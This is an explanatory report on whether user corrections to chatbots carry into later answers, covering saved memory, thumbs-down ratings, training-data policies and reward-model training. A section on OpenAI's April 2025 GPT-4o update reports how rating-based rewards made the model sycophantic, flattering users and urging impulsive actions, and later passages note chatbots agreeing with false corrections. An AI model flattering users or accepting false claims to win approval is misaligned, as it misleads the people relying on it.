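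One possible reason for drift is that the model's own wrong answer stays in the transcript. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how earlier replies affect the final answer by replacing each of them with the word "Acknowledged" and having the model write that answer again. On tasks with a clear pass or fail, 303 of 595 failures became successes, but 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Some of these changes may be chance, because repeated runs did not always give the same result. Even so, the experiment suggests that earlier replies can help as well as harm. In the library chat, deleting all the model's replies would remove its wrong answer, but also its statement that the library is closed on Sundays.

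Stating the corrected information from the start avoids most of the difficulty. When Chen and colleagues put the whole task in one message, with the new detail already in place of the old one, the same eight models solved 90.9% of the tasks.

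## What saved memory carries into later conversations

A chatbot can repeat last week's correction in a new chat because the product has added a note about it, or part of the old conversation, to the new input. So if a user corrects the chatbot about a library's hours, whether it gives the right hours next week depends on how well the product saves and retrieves information.

### From a correction to a note, and back into the input

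The product first has to save the correction. A user can ask for this directly ("Remember that the library is closed on Sundays"), but ChatGPT usually saves things without a request. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 saved memories from ChatGPT records that 80 people had obtained under European data protection law and donated to research. For 96% of these memories, the researchers found no phrase such as "remember" or "note that" in the user's message.

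ChatGPT was still fairly selective. Even in conversations where it saved something, it saved a memory after only about one in eleven of the 22,971 user messages. According to Dash and colleagues, OpenAI's rules allow ChatGPT to store information that will be useful across conversations, such as preferences and recurring tasks, but not trivial or short-lived facts. A library's Sunday hours could count as either.

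Suppose the model writes a note: "The user says the town library is closed on Sundays." The product stores the note under the user's account. It may also keep the whole chat in a form that software can search later.

In a later chat, the software has to pick out the relevant notes. A common method converts each note, and the user's new question, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If *u* is the list for the question and *v* the list for a note, the software can compare them by cosine similarity:

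similarity = *u*·*v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths as vectors. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, but this example uses two. If the question is (3, 4) and the library note is (4, 3), the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A note about the user's camera at (4, −3) would score 0, and the software would leave it out.

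*Field-Theoretic Memory for AI Agents* (2026) tests a new design against a system of this kind, which it treats as the standard. *Cognis* (2026) describes a memory system that combines embeddings with word matching, which is good at finding names that recur across conversations. The companies behind the main chatbots don't publish the details of their own systems.

Finally, the product inserts the selected note into the input. Leaving out the standing instructions and any other notes, the model receives this:

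| Part of the input | Text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Saved note | The user says the town library is closed on Sundays. | 15 |
| First question in the new chat | When is the town library open? | 9 |

If *q* is the question, *m* the note, and *W* the model's weights, the model computes P(next token | *m*, *q*, *W*) instead of P(next token | *q*, *W*), with *W* unchanged.

A note has one advantage over the original transcript, which is that it contains the correction without the chatbot's mistake.

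### How ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini handle memory

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's saved memories in April 2024 as a list of notes that ChatGPT wrote during a conversation, usually in response to a strong cue such as "remember". According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement from June 2026, using this feature was like talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. The notes also went out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through past chats and builds a description of the user. The June 2026 announcement introduced a much more capable version, first for paying users in the United States.

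By late October 2026, OpenAI was calling the new system "improved memory" and letting some users switch back to the list of notes. A correction about the library could therefore be stored as a separate note, as part of a longer description, or only in the old chat, which ChatGPT can consult when it seems relevant. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers and type corrections into it. A "Sources" list below some replies shows which memories, chats or files ChatGPT used, though it may be incomplete.

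Until August 2026, Claude summarised a user's chats every 24 hours. It now saves short notes by topic during the conversation, so a correction can reach the next chat. The user can read, edit or delete each note. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, which postdates the change, says memory is on by default for personal accounts. In Team and Enterprise accounts it is off until an owner turns it on, so a correction might carry over in a user's personal account but not in their work account.

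Claude can also search a paying user's past chats. In September 2025, Willison asked Claude to list its tools and found two for this, one that searched old conversations by content and another that fetched recent ones. He liked that these searches appear in the chat, because users can see when Claude is drawing on an earlier conversation.

Gemini users can enter facts in the settings or ask the chatbot to remember them. Google's undated help page *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives the example "Remember that I don't own a car." Gemini can also draw on past chats without being asked. Google began turning this feature on by default in August 2025, according to its announcement *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*. Replies that use saved information usually have the label "Your saved info", but Google warns that the label is sometimes wrong.

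All three products offer ways to keep a chat out of memory, but the details differ, particularly when a user deletes something.

| | ChatGPT (October 2026) | Claude (since August 2026) | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat that adds nothing to memory | Temporary chat, which can still use existing memories if the user allows it | Incognito chat | Temporary chat (August 2025) |
| User deletes the original chat | A separate saved memory remains | Notes made from the chat remain | Gemini may still find the information in a connected app (March 2026) |
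| User switches memory off | Past chats remain and can supply new memories if the user turns it on again | "Pause" keeps the notes; "reset" deletes them | Switching it off for one chat does not stop Gemini from using that chat in others (March 2026) |

A chat that adds nothing to memory may still stay on the company's servers for a time. Google keeps Gemini's temporary chats for 72 hours, according to BGR's *Google Gemini Chats Just Got More Personal*, which covered the feature's launch.

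Custom instructions differ from saved notes because the user writes them deliberately, so the product doesn't have to determine whether the information is worth saving. They can give the chatbot information, such as the library's hours, and specify how it should respond. OpenAI's undated help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* recommends using a saved memory, rather than relying on past chats, for anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind.

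ChatGPT can also use files the user has stored in their account. A correction typed into a chat does not edit those files. If one of them is an old leaflet with Sunday opening hours, ChatGPT could later retrieve the leaflet, the correction or both.

Memory can also be limited to a project, which keeps related chats and files together. Anthropic gives each Claude project its own memory, separate from other projects and from ordinary chats. ChatGPT offers a similar setting called project-only memory. Someone who corrects the library hours in a project like this may see the old error again in an ordinary chat on the same account.

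### Whose answers change, and for how long

A saved correction normally affects only the account where it was saved. Someone with a second account won't find the correction there unless they copy it across. Two people who use the same account share its saved memories, so one may benefit from a correction the other made. Colleagues in a company workspace don't automatically share memories, at least in Claude, where each member has individual memories that the workspace owner cannot view or edit.

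A saved note is stored outside the model's weights, so replacing the weights does not erase it, and the correction can outlast the model version that made the mistake. The companies don't seem to promise this explicitly, but Google's *Personal Intelligence*, an undated product page, says its personalisation works with every model users can currently select in Gemini. The same stored information can therefore be used with several sets of weights. A company can also restrict memory to certain models, as Google did in August 2025, when personalisation from past chats initially worked only with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

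Users can move some saved memories from one company's chatbot to another's. Anthropic has an experimental feature for importing memories from other AI services, and Google's undated *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* announces a way to bring memories and chat history to Gemini. A saved memory is easy to move because it is ordinary text that any chatbot can read.

A new model may use the same note differently, for instance by giving it more or less weight relative to what it learned in training. *Cognis* gives some indication of how much the choice of model matters, reporting tests of one memory system with eight models writing the answers. On questions that required information from several conversations, the main result was 86.5%, compared with 87.2% when Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers. The difference could be larger with other memory systems or older models.

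Changing the memory system may put saved corrections at more risk than changing the model. When Anthropic moved users to Claude's new memory in August 2026, it let them export the old memory until 9 September so they could paste back anything Claude seemed to have forgotten. A move like this can lose a correction even if the model's weights stay the same.

### How often memory works

For a correction to improve a later answer, the product has to save it, the software has to retrieve it into the model's input, and the model has to use it. If each step had a 90% chance of succeeding once the earlier steps had succeeded, the correction would work about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

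The companies don't publish these three chances separately, but OpenAI has tested the whole process. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* gives the scores:

| OpenAI's test | Earlier score | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 41.5% in 2024; 67.9% in 2025 | 82.8% |
| Following the user's preferences | 31.4% | 71.3% |
| Taking account of the passage of time | 52.2% in 2025 | 75.1% |

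This is a large improvement, but the newest system still failed on about one factual question in six. OpenAI designed the tests and ran them on its own product, so the scores are most useful for comparing versions of ChatGPT's memory. They are less reliable for estimating how often a passing correction about a library would carry over to later conversations.

LongMemEval (Wu et al., 2025) is a common test for memory systems. It has 500 questions, each about a history of at least 50 conversations. Some concern information that someone later corrected or replaced, which makes them unusually close to the library case. *Beyond Recall* (2026) reports that published overall scores range from 68% to 85%, depending on the system, the model and the version of the test.

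*Cognis* reports a score of 92.3% on LongMemEval's questions about changed information. Its developers credit a step that looks for an existing note on the same subject and replaces it, instead of adding a second note that contradicts the first. That explanation sounds plausible, and replacement would be the right way to treat a note that the library opens on Sundays. But the developers were testing their own system, and LongMemEval measures only whether a system can find facts people stated in earlier chats. It doesn't measure how often ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would save the library correction in ordinary use.

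### Where a correction gets lost

Some corrections are never saved to memory. The study of donated records can't show how often this happens in ChatGPT, because it examined only memories that ChatGPT had saved. Some omissions are deliberate. By default, Claude does not save notes on health, religion, politics and similar subjects, so a user who corrects Claude about their medical condition may have to do so again in the next chat, unless they have turned on memory for sensitive topics.

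The product may also save something broader than the user meant. "The town library is closed on Sundays" could become "The user doesn't go to the library on Sundays", which is a claim about a person and may be false. Dash and colleagues found that 84% of the memories they studied were directly grounded in what the user had said, which leaves about one in six that were not. They take the result as a sign that memory is generally faithful. Just over half of the memories contained psychological information, such as a note that a user has a fear of failure, particularly in major career decisions. Someone could easily say something like that about one bad week.

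Memory can also preserve the user's own mistakes. If the user had wrongly told the chatbot that the library was closed on Tuesdays, the note could carry that error into later chats, when the user might no longer remember making it.

A correct note can go out of date. In an example from OpenAI, a user back from Singapore asks for takeaway food, and ChatGPT suggests places there. The newer system is supposed to revise its memory when the trip ends, changing "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". The software can use the trip's date to time that change, but a note about a library's hours doesn't show when they will change. If the library starts opening on Sundays, the note will be wrong until someone corrects it. It could also cause a newer model to give a wrong answer when it would otherwise have given the right one.

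Sometimes the note is correct but the software doesn't retrieve it. OpenAI says that ChatGPT searches a user's history for context only when it is likely to help. "When is the town library open?" should be an easy case because it shares several words with the note. "Could I return my books this weekend?" is harder, because the software has to connect books with the library and the weekend with Sunday.

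Even when a saved note is retrieved, the model may ignore it or follow older information that is also in the input. OpenAI's score for following preferences doesn't distinguish these failures from a failure to retrieve the preference. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) addresses part of the problem with a test called Memora, which requires answers to combine information from several conversations without relying on memories that later events have made invalid.

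Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, says that a user who corrects an old company name in one file will get the right name in every conversation afterwards. Editing the file should make this much more likely, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because the model still has to use what the file contains.

Users can't always check what the product has kept. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika in June and July 2026. They created two fictional users with personal details that a chatbot would be unlikely to guess, mentioned those details in conversation, and then asked about them in various ways. On average, the memory visible to users contained about 20% fewer of the details than the products had stored. A correction that is missing from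 the visible memory may therefore still be stored.

The researchers also deleted everything they could and asked again. Deletion greatly reduced what the chatbots revealed, but all five still revealed something. The experiment used only two fictional users, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens to real people. It also took place before Anthropic changed Claude's memory.

A mistaken correction is hard to remove partly because the same information can be in several places. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users to delete the saved memory, the chat where they first shared the information, and any copies in the memory summary, files or connected apps. Selecting "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the information up but leaves the source in place.

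## What happens when a user presses thumbs-down

Instead of arguing with the chatbot about the library, the user can press the thumbs-down button under its answer. The company may use this rating to train a later model, so the user's complaint could affect that model's weights. But the process is long, and a rating gives the company much less information than a correction would.

### What the button sends

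Pressing the button usually opens a short form. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT users can pick an issue, such as "Safety or Legal concern", from a menu. Guideflow's *How to give negative feedback on a response in Claude.ai*, a third-party tutorial, shows a similar menu in Claude and a box for saying what was unsatisfying. Gemini users who choose "Bad response" can then add a reason, a comment and any files they uploaded earlier in the chat, according to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*.

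All three companies may also take the conversation itself.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company may use along with the rating | The entire conversation | The entire conversation, including custom styles and preferences | The conversation, including files and personal content from connected apps |
| Can a rated chat go into training if the user has switched training off? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
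| How long the company keeps it | No period given in OpenAI's help pages on training | Up to 5 years | Up to 3 years, if staff have reviewed it |

ChatGPT users can opt out of training by turning off "Improve the model for everyone", but giving an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down overrides that choice, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. OpenAI says it does not train on temporary chats, but its help page doesn't cover whether rating an answer in one changes that.

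Google's equivalent setting is called "Keep activity". If a user sends feedback while it is off, Google collects the last 24 hours of their chats as context, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Someone who rates the library answer could therefore also send Google a conversation about their health from the same morning.

Anthropic's help page says Anthropic "may" train on rated chats. The company's terms appear firmer. According to a copy on ConductAtlas, a site that monitors such documents, Anthropic "will" use material for training when a user gives feedback about it, even if the user has opted out. Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. It also leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless someone has copied it into the chat.

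The buttons stay on the screen after a user opts out of training. In the OpenAI forum thread *Thumbs up/down appear = Conversation used for training?*, o.auth worried that the buttons meant OpenAI was training on the chats. Another user replied that they were still visible with training off. Users therefore can't tell from the buttons whether training is off, but pressing one can override the setting.

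The exception can also apply to chats at work. Anthropic does not train on its business customers' chats by default, but it may train on a conversation if a single employee rates an answer in it. The owner of a Team or Enterprise account can prevent this by disabling ratings. In OpenAI's Playground, a page where developers try out its models, the thumbs-down button is missing until an organisation's owner turns it on, according to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*.

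### Why a rating is not a correction

Suppose the user gives a thumbs-down to "It is open every day, including Sundays" and leaves no comment. The company learns that somebody disliked the answer, but not why. The answer may have been wrong or too short, or the user may have wanted the hours rather than the days.

Even if the user selects a label like "inaccurate", most of the information is still missing. A library can be open or closed on each of seven days, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible weekly patterns. Knowing that "open every day" is wrong rules out only one of them. Knowing that the library is closed on Sundays rules out half, and it answers the question the user cares about.

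The user may have given the right answer in a comment or in the conversation, but the company still has to find it and check it. Google says that human reviewers read a subset of Gemini chats, judge whether the answers were inaccurate and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. If the library chat reached a reviewer, the text used in training could be the reviewer's answer rather than the user's. The reviewer would also have to look up the small library's opening hours.

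Some reports can change ChatGPT's answers without any training. OpenAI says its Model Quality team may review websites users report and apply filters so that ChatGPT stops relying on unreliable sources. If ChatGPT had found the Sunday hours on an outdated website, reporting that site could improve later answers without changing the model's weights.

Nothing in the companies' descriptions suggests that a rating helps in the current chat. The rating goes to the company's feedback system, not into the context window. The model generates each answer afresh, so the rating doesn't move a better answer up a stored list the way some users imagine. A user who wants the chatbot to stop recommending a Sunday visit still has to type the correction.

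### Who gives feedback, and what they can say

In *Constraining Participation* (2024), Ned Cooper and Alexandra Zafiroglu of the Australian National University studied what ChatGPT's feedback features let people tell OpenAI. They surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, about six months after the product's launch. They recruited some through social media, developer forums and a ChatGPT chat server, and others through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research.

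| Type of feedback | Share of all respondents who had given it | Of those, share who gave it at least about half the times they used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 76.0% | 53.3% |
| Judging a regenerated answer better, worse or the same | 62.9% | 47.4% |
| Written comment | 29.0% | 26.4% |

These figures don't show how common ratings are among ChatGPT users, because the researchers screened the Prolific respondents for people who had given feedback. They are more useful for comparing types of feedback. Far fewer people had ever written a comment than had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the comment is the only part of the form where someone could write that the library is closed on Sundays.

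More than three-quarters of the respondents were between 18 and 34, 63% were men, and 21% worked or had worked in AI or a related field. Daily users were more likely than others to press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments. Both associations were weak, at about 0.17 and 0.15 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Among the 78 respondents who had given no feedback through the interface, the most common reason was that they didn't know they could.

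People most often said they wrote comments to contribute to AI development. Concern about social or ethical problems was the least common motive among those the survey listed. When Cooper and Zafiroglu asked whether OpenAI had addressed the reason for their comment, 47% neither agreed nor disagreed. Only 11% had received any follow-up.

Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that the interface limits what users can contribute. Users have to talk to ChatGPT before they can rate it, they rate alone, and at the time of the study they could not change a rating after sending it. They also had less room to comment than at launch, when OpenAI ran a competition inviting free-form reports of possible harms, with $500 in credits for winners. By May 2024, a list of categories had replaced the open text box that appeared after a thumbs-down.

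The list of restrictions is convincing, but the survey is weaker evidence that they cause users to focus on performance. Everyone used the same interface, so there was no comparison group, and respondents with this much technical experience might have cared mostly about performance anyway. The authors acknowledge that their sample does not represent ChatGPT users. Their preferred remedy is for companies and the public to discuss what language models are for, which would go well beyond fixing wrong answers.

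### How many ratings become a change in the weights

A rating can affect the weights only after the company has combined it with other data in a training run. Companies don't publish the full procedure, but the main steps are well known.

The company gathers rated conversations and decides which to use. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data, and Anthropic says it filters or obscures sensitive data. A company would also want to remove spam and ratings that make no sense.

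**Training a reward model.** A reward model is a separate model that reads a question and an answer and produces a score. Developers usually train it on comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. ChatGPT has sometimes collected such comparisons from users, by showing two answers side by side. If *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*) are the scores of answers *a* and *b*, the standard formula for the probability that a person prefers *a* is

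P(*a* preferred to *b*) = σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

This is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. The function σ turns any number into a probability.

Suppose *a* is "The library is closed on Sundays" and scores 1.5, while *b* is "It is open every day" and scores 0.5. The difference is 1, so by the formula *a*'s chance of winning is 73%. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give 95%.

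If the person does prefer *a*, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the person prefers *b*, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and training changes the reward model's weights more. Either way, training raises the score of the preferred answer relative to the other. After many thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no person has judged.

A single thumbs-down doesn't fit this formula because there is no second answer. A simple alternative is to treat the score as a prediction of the rating:

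P(thumbs-up for *a*) = σ(*r*(*a*))

A score of 1.5 means the reward model predicts an 82% probability of a thumbs-up. If the user presses thumbs-down, the loss is −log 0.18, or about 1.70, and training lowers the score. Another method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, trains the chatbot directly on single answers labelled good or bad, without a separate reward model.

A single rating can reflect the question as well as the answer. People may press thumbs-down more often after asking about a tax bill than after asking for a poem, even if the answers are equally good. A reward model trained on single ratings can therefore give a good answer a low score because the question was unwelcome. Comparisons largely avoid this problem because both answers respond to the same question, so anything that raises or lowers both scores equally cancels out in *r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*).

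**Reinforcement learning.** Next, the developer trains the chatbot itself. It writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the software adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In its simplest form, the update is

W ← W + η(*R* − *R̄*)∇log P(answer | *x*, W)

Here *R* is the answer's reward, *R̄* is the average reward for answers to the same prompt, and η is again the learning rate. If the two library answers were the only ones, the average would be 1, so the update would make the answer that scored 1.5 more likely and the one that scored 0.5 less likely.

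The prompts don't have to include the library question. If they don't, the user's rating can affect the chatbot only through whatever general pattern the reward model has learned, such as a preference for answers that tell people to check the website.

The company tests the new weights and, if satisfied, releases them as a new model version. Until then, the thumbs-down has no effect on the chatbot people are using.

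This process can improve factual accuracy. According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, cited by Cooper and Zafiroglu, the company used feedback on non-factual ChatGPT answers to train reward models that made GPT-4 invent things less often than GPT-3.5. The users' reports helped to show where the model went wrong, but OpenAI also used additional comparisons, labelled for the purpose by other people, to help show which answers were better.

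### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest public case of ratings helping to change a chatbot is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that OpenAI had to undo. The company released it over 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. ChatGPT became noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

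OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. In the shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it attributed the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers to too much attention to short-term feedback. It described the training in the longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which followed on 2 May.

OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. It decides how much each signal counts. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, this and other changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

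In a made-up example of how that could happen, a user asks ChatGPT about a plan to put all their savings into a friend's café. The table gives invented rewards for two possible answers, assuming the software simply averages the signals.

| Answer | Primary reward | Reward based on ratings | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the risks | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| Praises the user's courage | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

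Training favours the answer about risks when it uses only the primary reward, but it favours the praise once the ratings count equally, even though the primary reward for each answer has not changed.

It is uncertain how much the ratings contributed to the shift. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It did not publish an experiment that trained the same model with and without the new signal, or say how it had turned individual ratings into a reward. The shorter account also describes thumbs ratings as an established part of training, so the April update may have changed how OpenAI used them rather than introduced them.

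The problem got through several checks. OpenAI ran automated tests on sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their responses with those of other users. The users with the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

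The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI uses such tests to track thumbs ratings, preferences between two answers and patterns of use. If a model has learned in training to earn thumbs-up by flattering people, a test that counts thumbs-up will tend to make it look better.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions, which took effect quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours and removed the effect of the new reward signal.

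OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy as part of its release process and to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch. It also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It did not promise to stop using ratings, and it said a thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong.

If OpenAI's account is right, then, user ratings have affected the model. But this differs greatly from a chatbot learning a correction. The ratings influenced the weights only in aggregate, through a training run, and pushed the model in a direction that no single user had asked for. Someone who gave a thumbs-up to a kind reply had not asked for a chatbot that would encourage other people to act on impulse.

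Ratings of replies to corrections could have a similar effect. Suppose many users wrongly insist that their library is closed on Tuesdays, the chatbot disagrees, and they press thumbs-down. A reward model trained on those ratings could give higher scores to replies that agree with the user. The next version of the chatbot might then accept corrections more readily, true or false, without becoming any more accurate about library hours.

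## How conversations become training data, and what one correction weighs

Even if a user never touches the rating buttons, the company still has a record of the library chat and may be allowed to train on it. People who expect their correction to appear in the next version are relying on the company to train on that record.

### Storing, permitting, selecting and learning

When people say that a company "trains on our chats", they treat four events as one. The company stores the chat. Its terms and the user's settings permit training on it. A person or, more likely, software selects it for a training set. Finally, training on it changes how a later model answers.

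A company that stores a conversation doesn't necessarily have permission to train on it. When developers call Claude from their own programs, Anthropic keeps the text for up to 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*, but by default it may not train on that text. A user of the ordinary app may allow training and then delete the library chat, in which case Anthropic says it will not train future models on it. OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days unless it has already stripped them of identifying details and separated them from the account.

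A change in the weights can outlast the chat that caused it. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, if a user switches training off, the company stops using their stored chats in future training runs, but the data stays in runs already under way and in models already trained. OpenAI promises only to keep new conversations out of training after a user opts out.

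Users can see and change whether they allow training on their chats, but they can't see whether the company selected a particular chat or whether the model learned anything from it.

### What the companies permit themselves

A company with an opt-out rule may train on a user's chats unless the user changes a setting, while a company with an opt-in rule needs the user's agreement first. The table lists the companies' own rules for personal accounts in autumn 2026.

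| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the privacy policy or notice | 18 May 2026 | In force since 8 July 2026 | 13 October 2026 |
| Training on personal chats | Opt-out | Opt-out (opt-in until autumn 2025) | Opt-out |
| Setting that stops it | "Improve the model for everyone" | "Help improve our AI models" | "Keep activity" |
| Chats excluded even with the setting on | Temporary chats | Incognito chats | Temporary chats |
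| How long the company keeps a chat | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Up to 5 years for training if the setting is on; a 30-day period if it is off | 18 months unless the user changes this; 72 hours if the setting is off; up to 3 years if staff have reviewed it |
| Business accounts | Not used by default | Not used by default | Different terms may apply |

There are several smaller exceptions besides the one for rated answers. OpenAI may train on sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive cybersecurity work, even if the user has switched training off. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has a separate setting for the extra material it collects from a programmer's files. If Anthropic's safety software flags a chat, the company may use it to train the models that detect misuse. Google says no Gemini setting controls its use of chats to create anonymised data for improving its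 services.

Anthropic's rule is the newest of the three. Unlike its competitors, the company had not trained on consumer chats unless users explicitly agreed, according to heise online's *Opt-out required*. It announced a new policy on 28 August 2025. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October to choose whether to allow training, after which they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. New users choose when they sign up.

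Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the revised policy lets Anthropic use chats unless the user disables the setting. Her label fits the policy better, although people who have to answer a question before continuing will probably notice it. The change applied only to new or resumed chats, so adding one line to an old conversation about the library would have brought that conversation under the new rule.

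Anthropic does not seem to have changed this choice in 2026. Its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists revisions in January and July, which dealt with health data, connected apps, identity checks and similar matters.

The other large American developers have broadly similar rules. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six appeared to train on consumer chats by default after Anthropic changed its rule. Microsoft let users opt out, and excluded the contents of uploaded files and the chats of signed-in users under 18. The researchers found no clear way to opt out at Meta. Business customers were generally exempt by default, which King and colleagues call a two-tier system.

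The evidence for "all six" is uneven. Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice inside its Nova chatbot, and their summary table lists Amazon as "Not Specified". They reported finding no clear way to opt out at Google, but their table lists one. Google's current notice describes opting out by turning off "Keep activity".

These documents are difficult even for specialists. King and colleagues needed six of them to establish what OpenAI did with chats. For *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues answered 59 questions about the terms of six chatbots as they stood on 6 November 2025. Two people read each set of terms, and their answers differed in 86 cases. In 57 of these, only one reader had reported any information, and in the other 29 they reported different information.

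Pandit and colleagues also found that none of the six companies assured users that its chatbot's answers would be accurate. A user who reports that a chatbot gave the wrong opening hours therefore can't cite the terms to insist on the right ones next time.

### From the log to a new version

OpenAI divides model development into preparing data, pre-training, post-training, and evaluation and improvement after release. Pre-training teaches the model to continue text, and post-training covers fine-tuning and methods that use people's preferences. No major company publishes the full path of a chat through these stages, but company statements and some published methods give a reasonable picture.

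A company first has to choose from a huge number of chats. King and colleagues put the number of ChatGPT users at 700 million in August 2025. If each sent ten messages a week, the weekly total would be 7 billion. A company that drew 10 million of those messages at random would have a 1 in 700 chance of picking any particular one.

Developers probably favor some conversations over others when choosing training data. Anthropic told users in 2025 that their data would help future models with skills like coding, analysis and reasoning, so it would probably give low priority to a short exchange about opening hours.

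The next step is to remove personal information. Anthropic prepares ordinary chats much as it does rated ones, unlinking them from the user's ID and filtering sensitive data, according to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*. Among the six developers King and colleagues studied, only Microsoft described removing particular items from chats, such as names, phone numbers and street addresses. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users and found that removing personal information was one of the few things that made sharing chats more acceptable to them.

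This step could ruin the library correction. The user wrote "The library is closed on Sundays" without naming the town. The chatbot may have identified the library from the user's location or a saved note, but that information may be lost when the company separates the chat from the account. A model could then learn from the correction only that libraries close on Sundays, which is false of many libraries.

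Developers also filter out spam, duplicates and poor or unsafe text. Software can do this for billions of messages, but it couldn't easily establish who was right about one building. The chatbot's reply, "You're right", doesn't help, because chatbots often agree with false corrections.

The company then has to turn the chat into training data. It could use the text as it stands, but an early published example worked differently. Willison (2023), in *It's infuriatingly hard to understand how closed models train on their input*, cites OpenAI's description of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI had its annotators remove personal information from prompts that customers had submitted. Other people, called labellers, wrote examples of good answers and ranked several answers from the model. OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the results.

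In that procedure, someone else answers the question the customer supplies. A later message saying "The library is closed on Sundays" would matter only if a labeller saw it, believed it and used it. But InstructGPT predates ChatGPT, and Willison said he had no idea whether OpenAI treated ChatGPT conversations the same way.

Other methods do learn from what users type next. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) started with WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. A language model searched them for messages in which users expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction with the previous answer, and summarised what those users wanted. Each answer that had disappointed a user became the rejected half of a pair, and a model given the summary of that user's wishes wrote the preferred half. Models fine-tuned on the resulting pairs, about 20,000 in all, agreed better with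 users' preferences in the researchers' tests.

In the library chat, the method could pair the rejected answer "It is open every day, including Sundays" with a preferred answer saying that the library is closed on Sundays. The training data would then include what the user said was wrong as well as the fact that they complained. But the method is designed to find out what users want, so if the user had wrongly said that the library was closed on Tuesdays, it could have produced a pair that taught the mistake.

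Direct preference optimisation is a common way to train a chatbot on such pairs without a separate reward model. Let *a* be the preferred answer and *b* the rejected one. *P* is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and *P*₀ is the probability from a copy of the model frozen before this training began. The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(β[log(*P*(*a*)/*P*₀(*a*)) − log(*P*(*b*)/*P*₀(*b*))])

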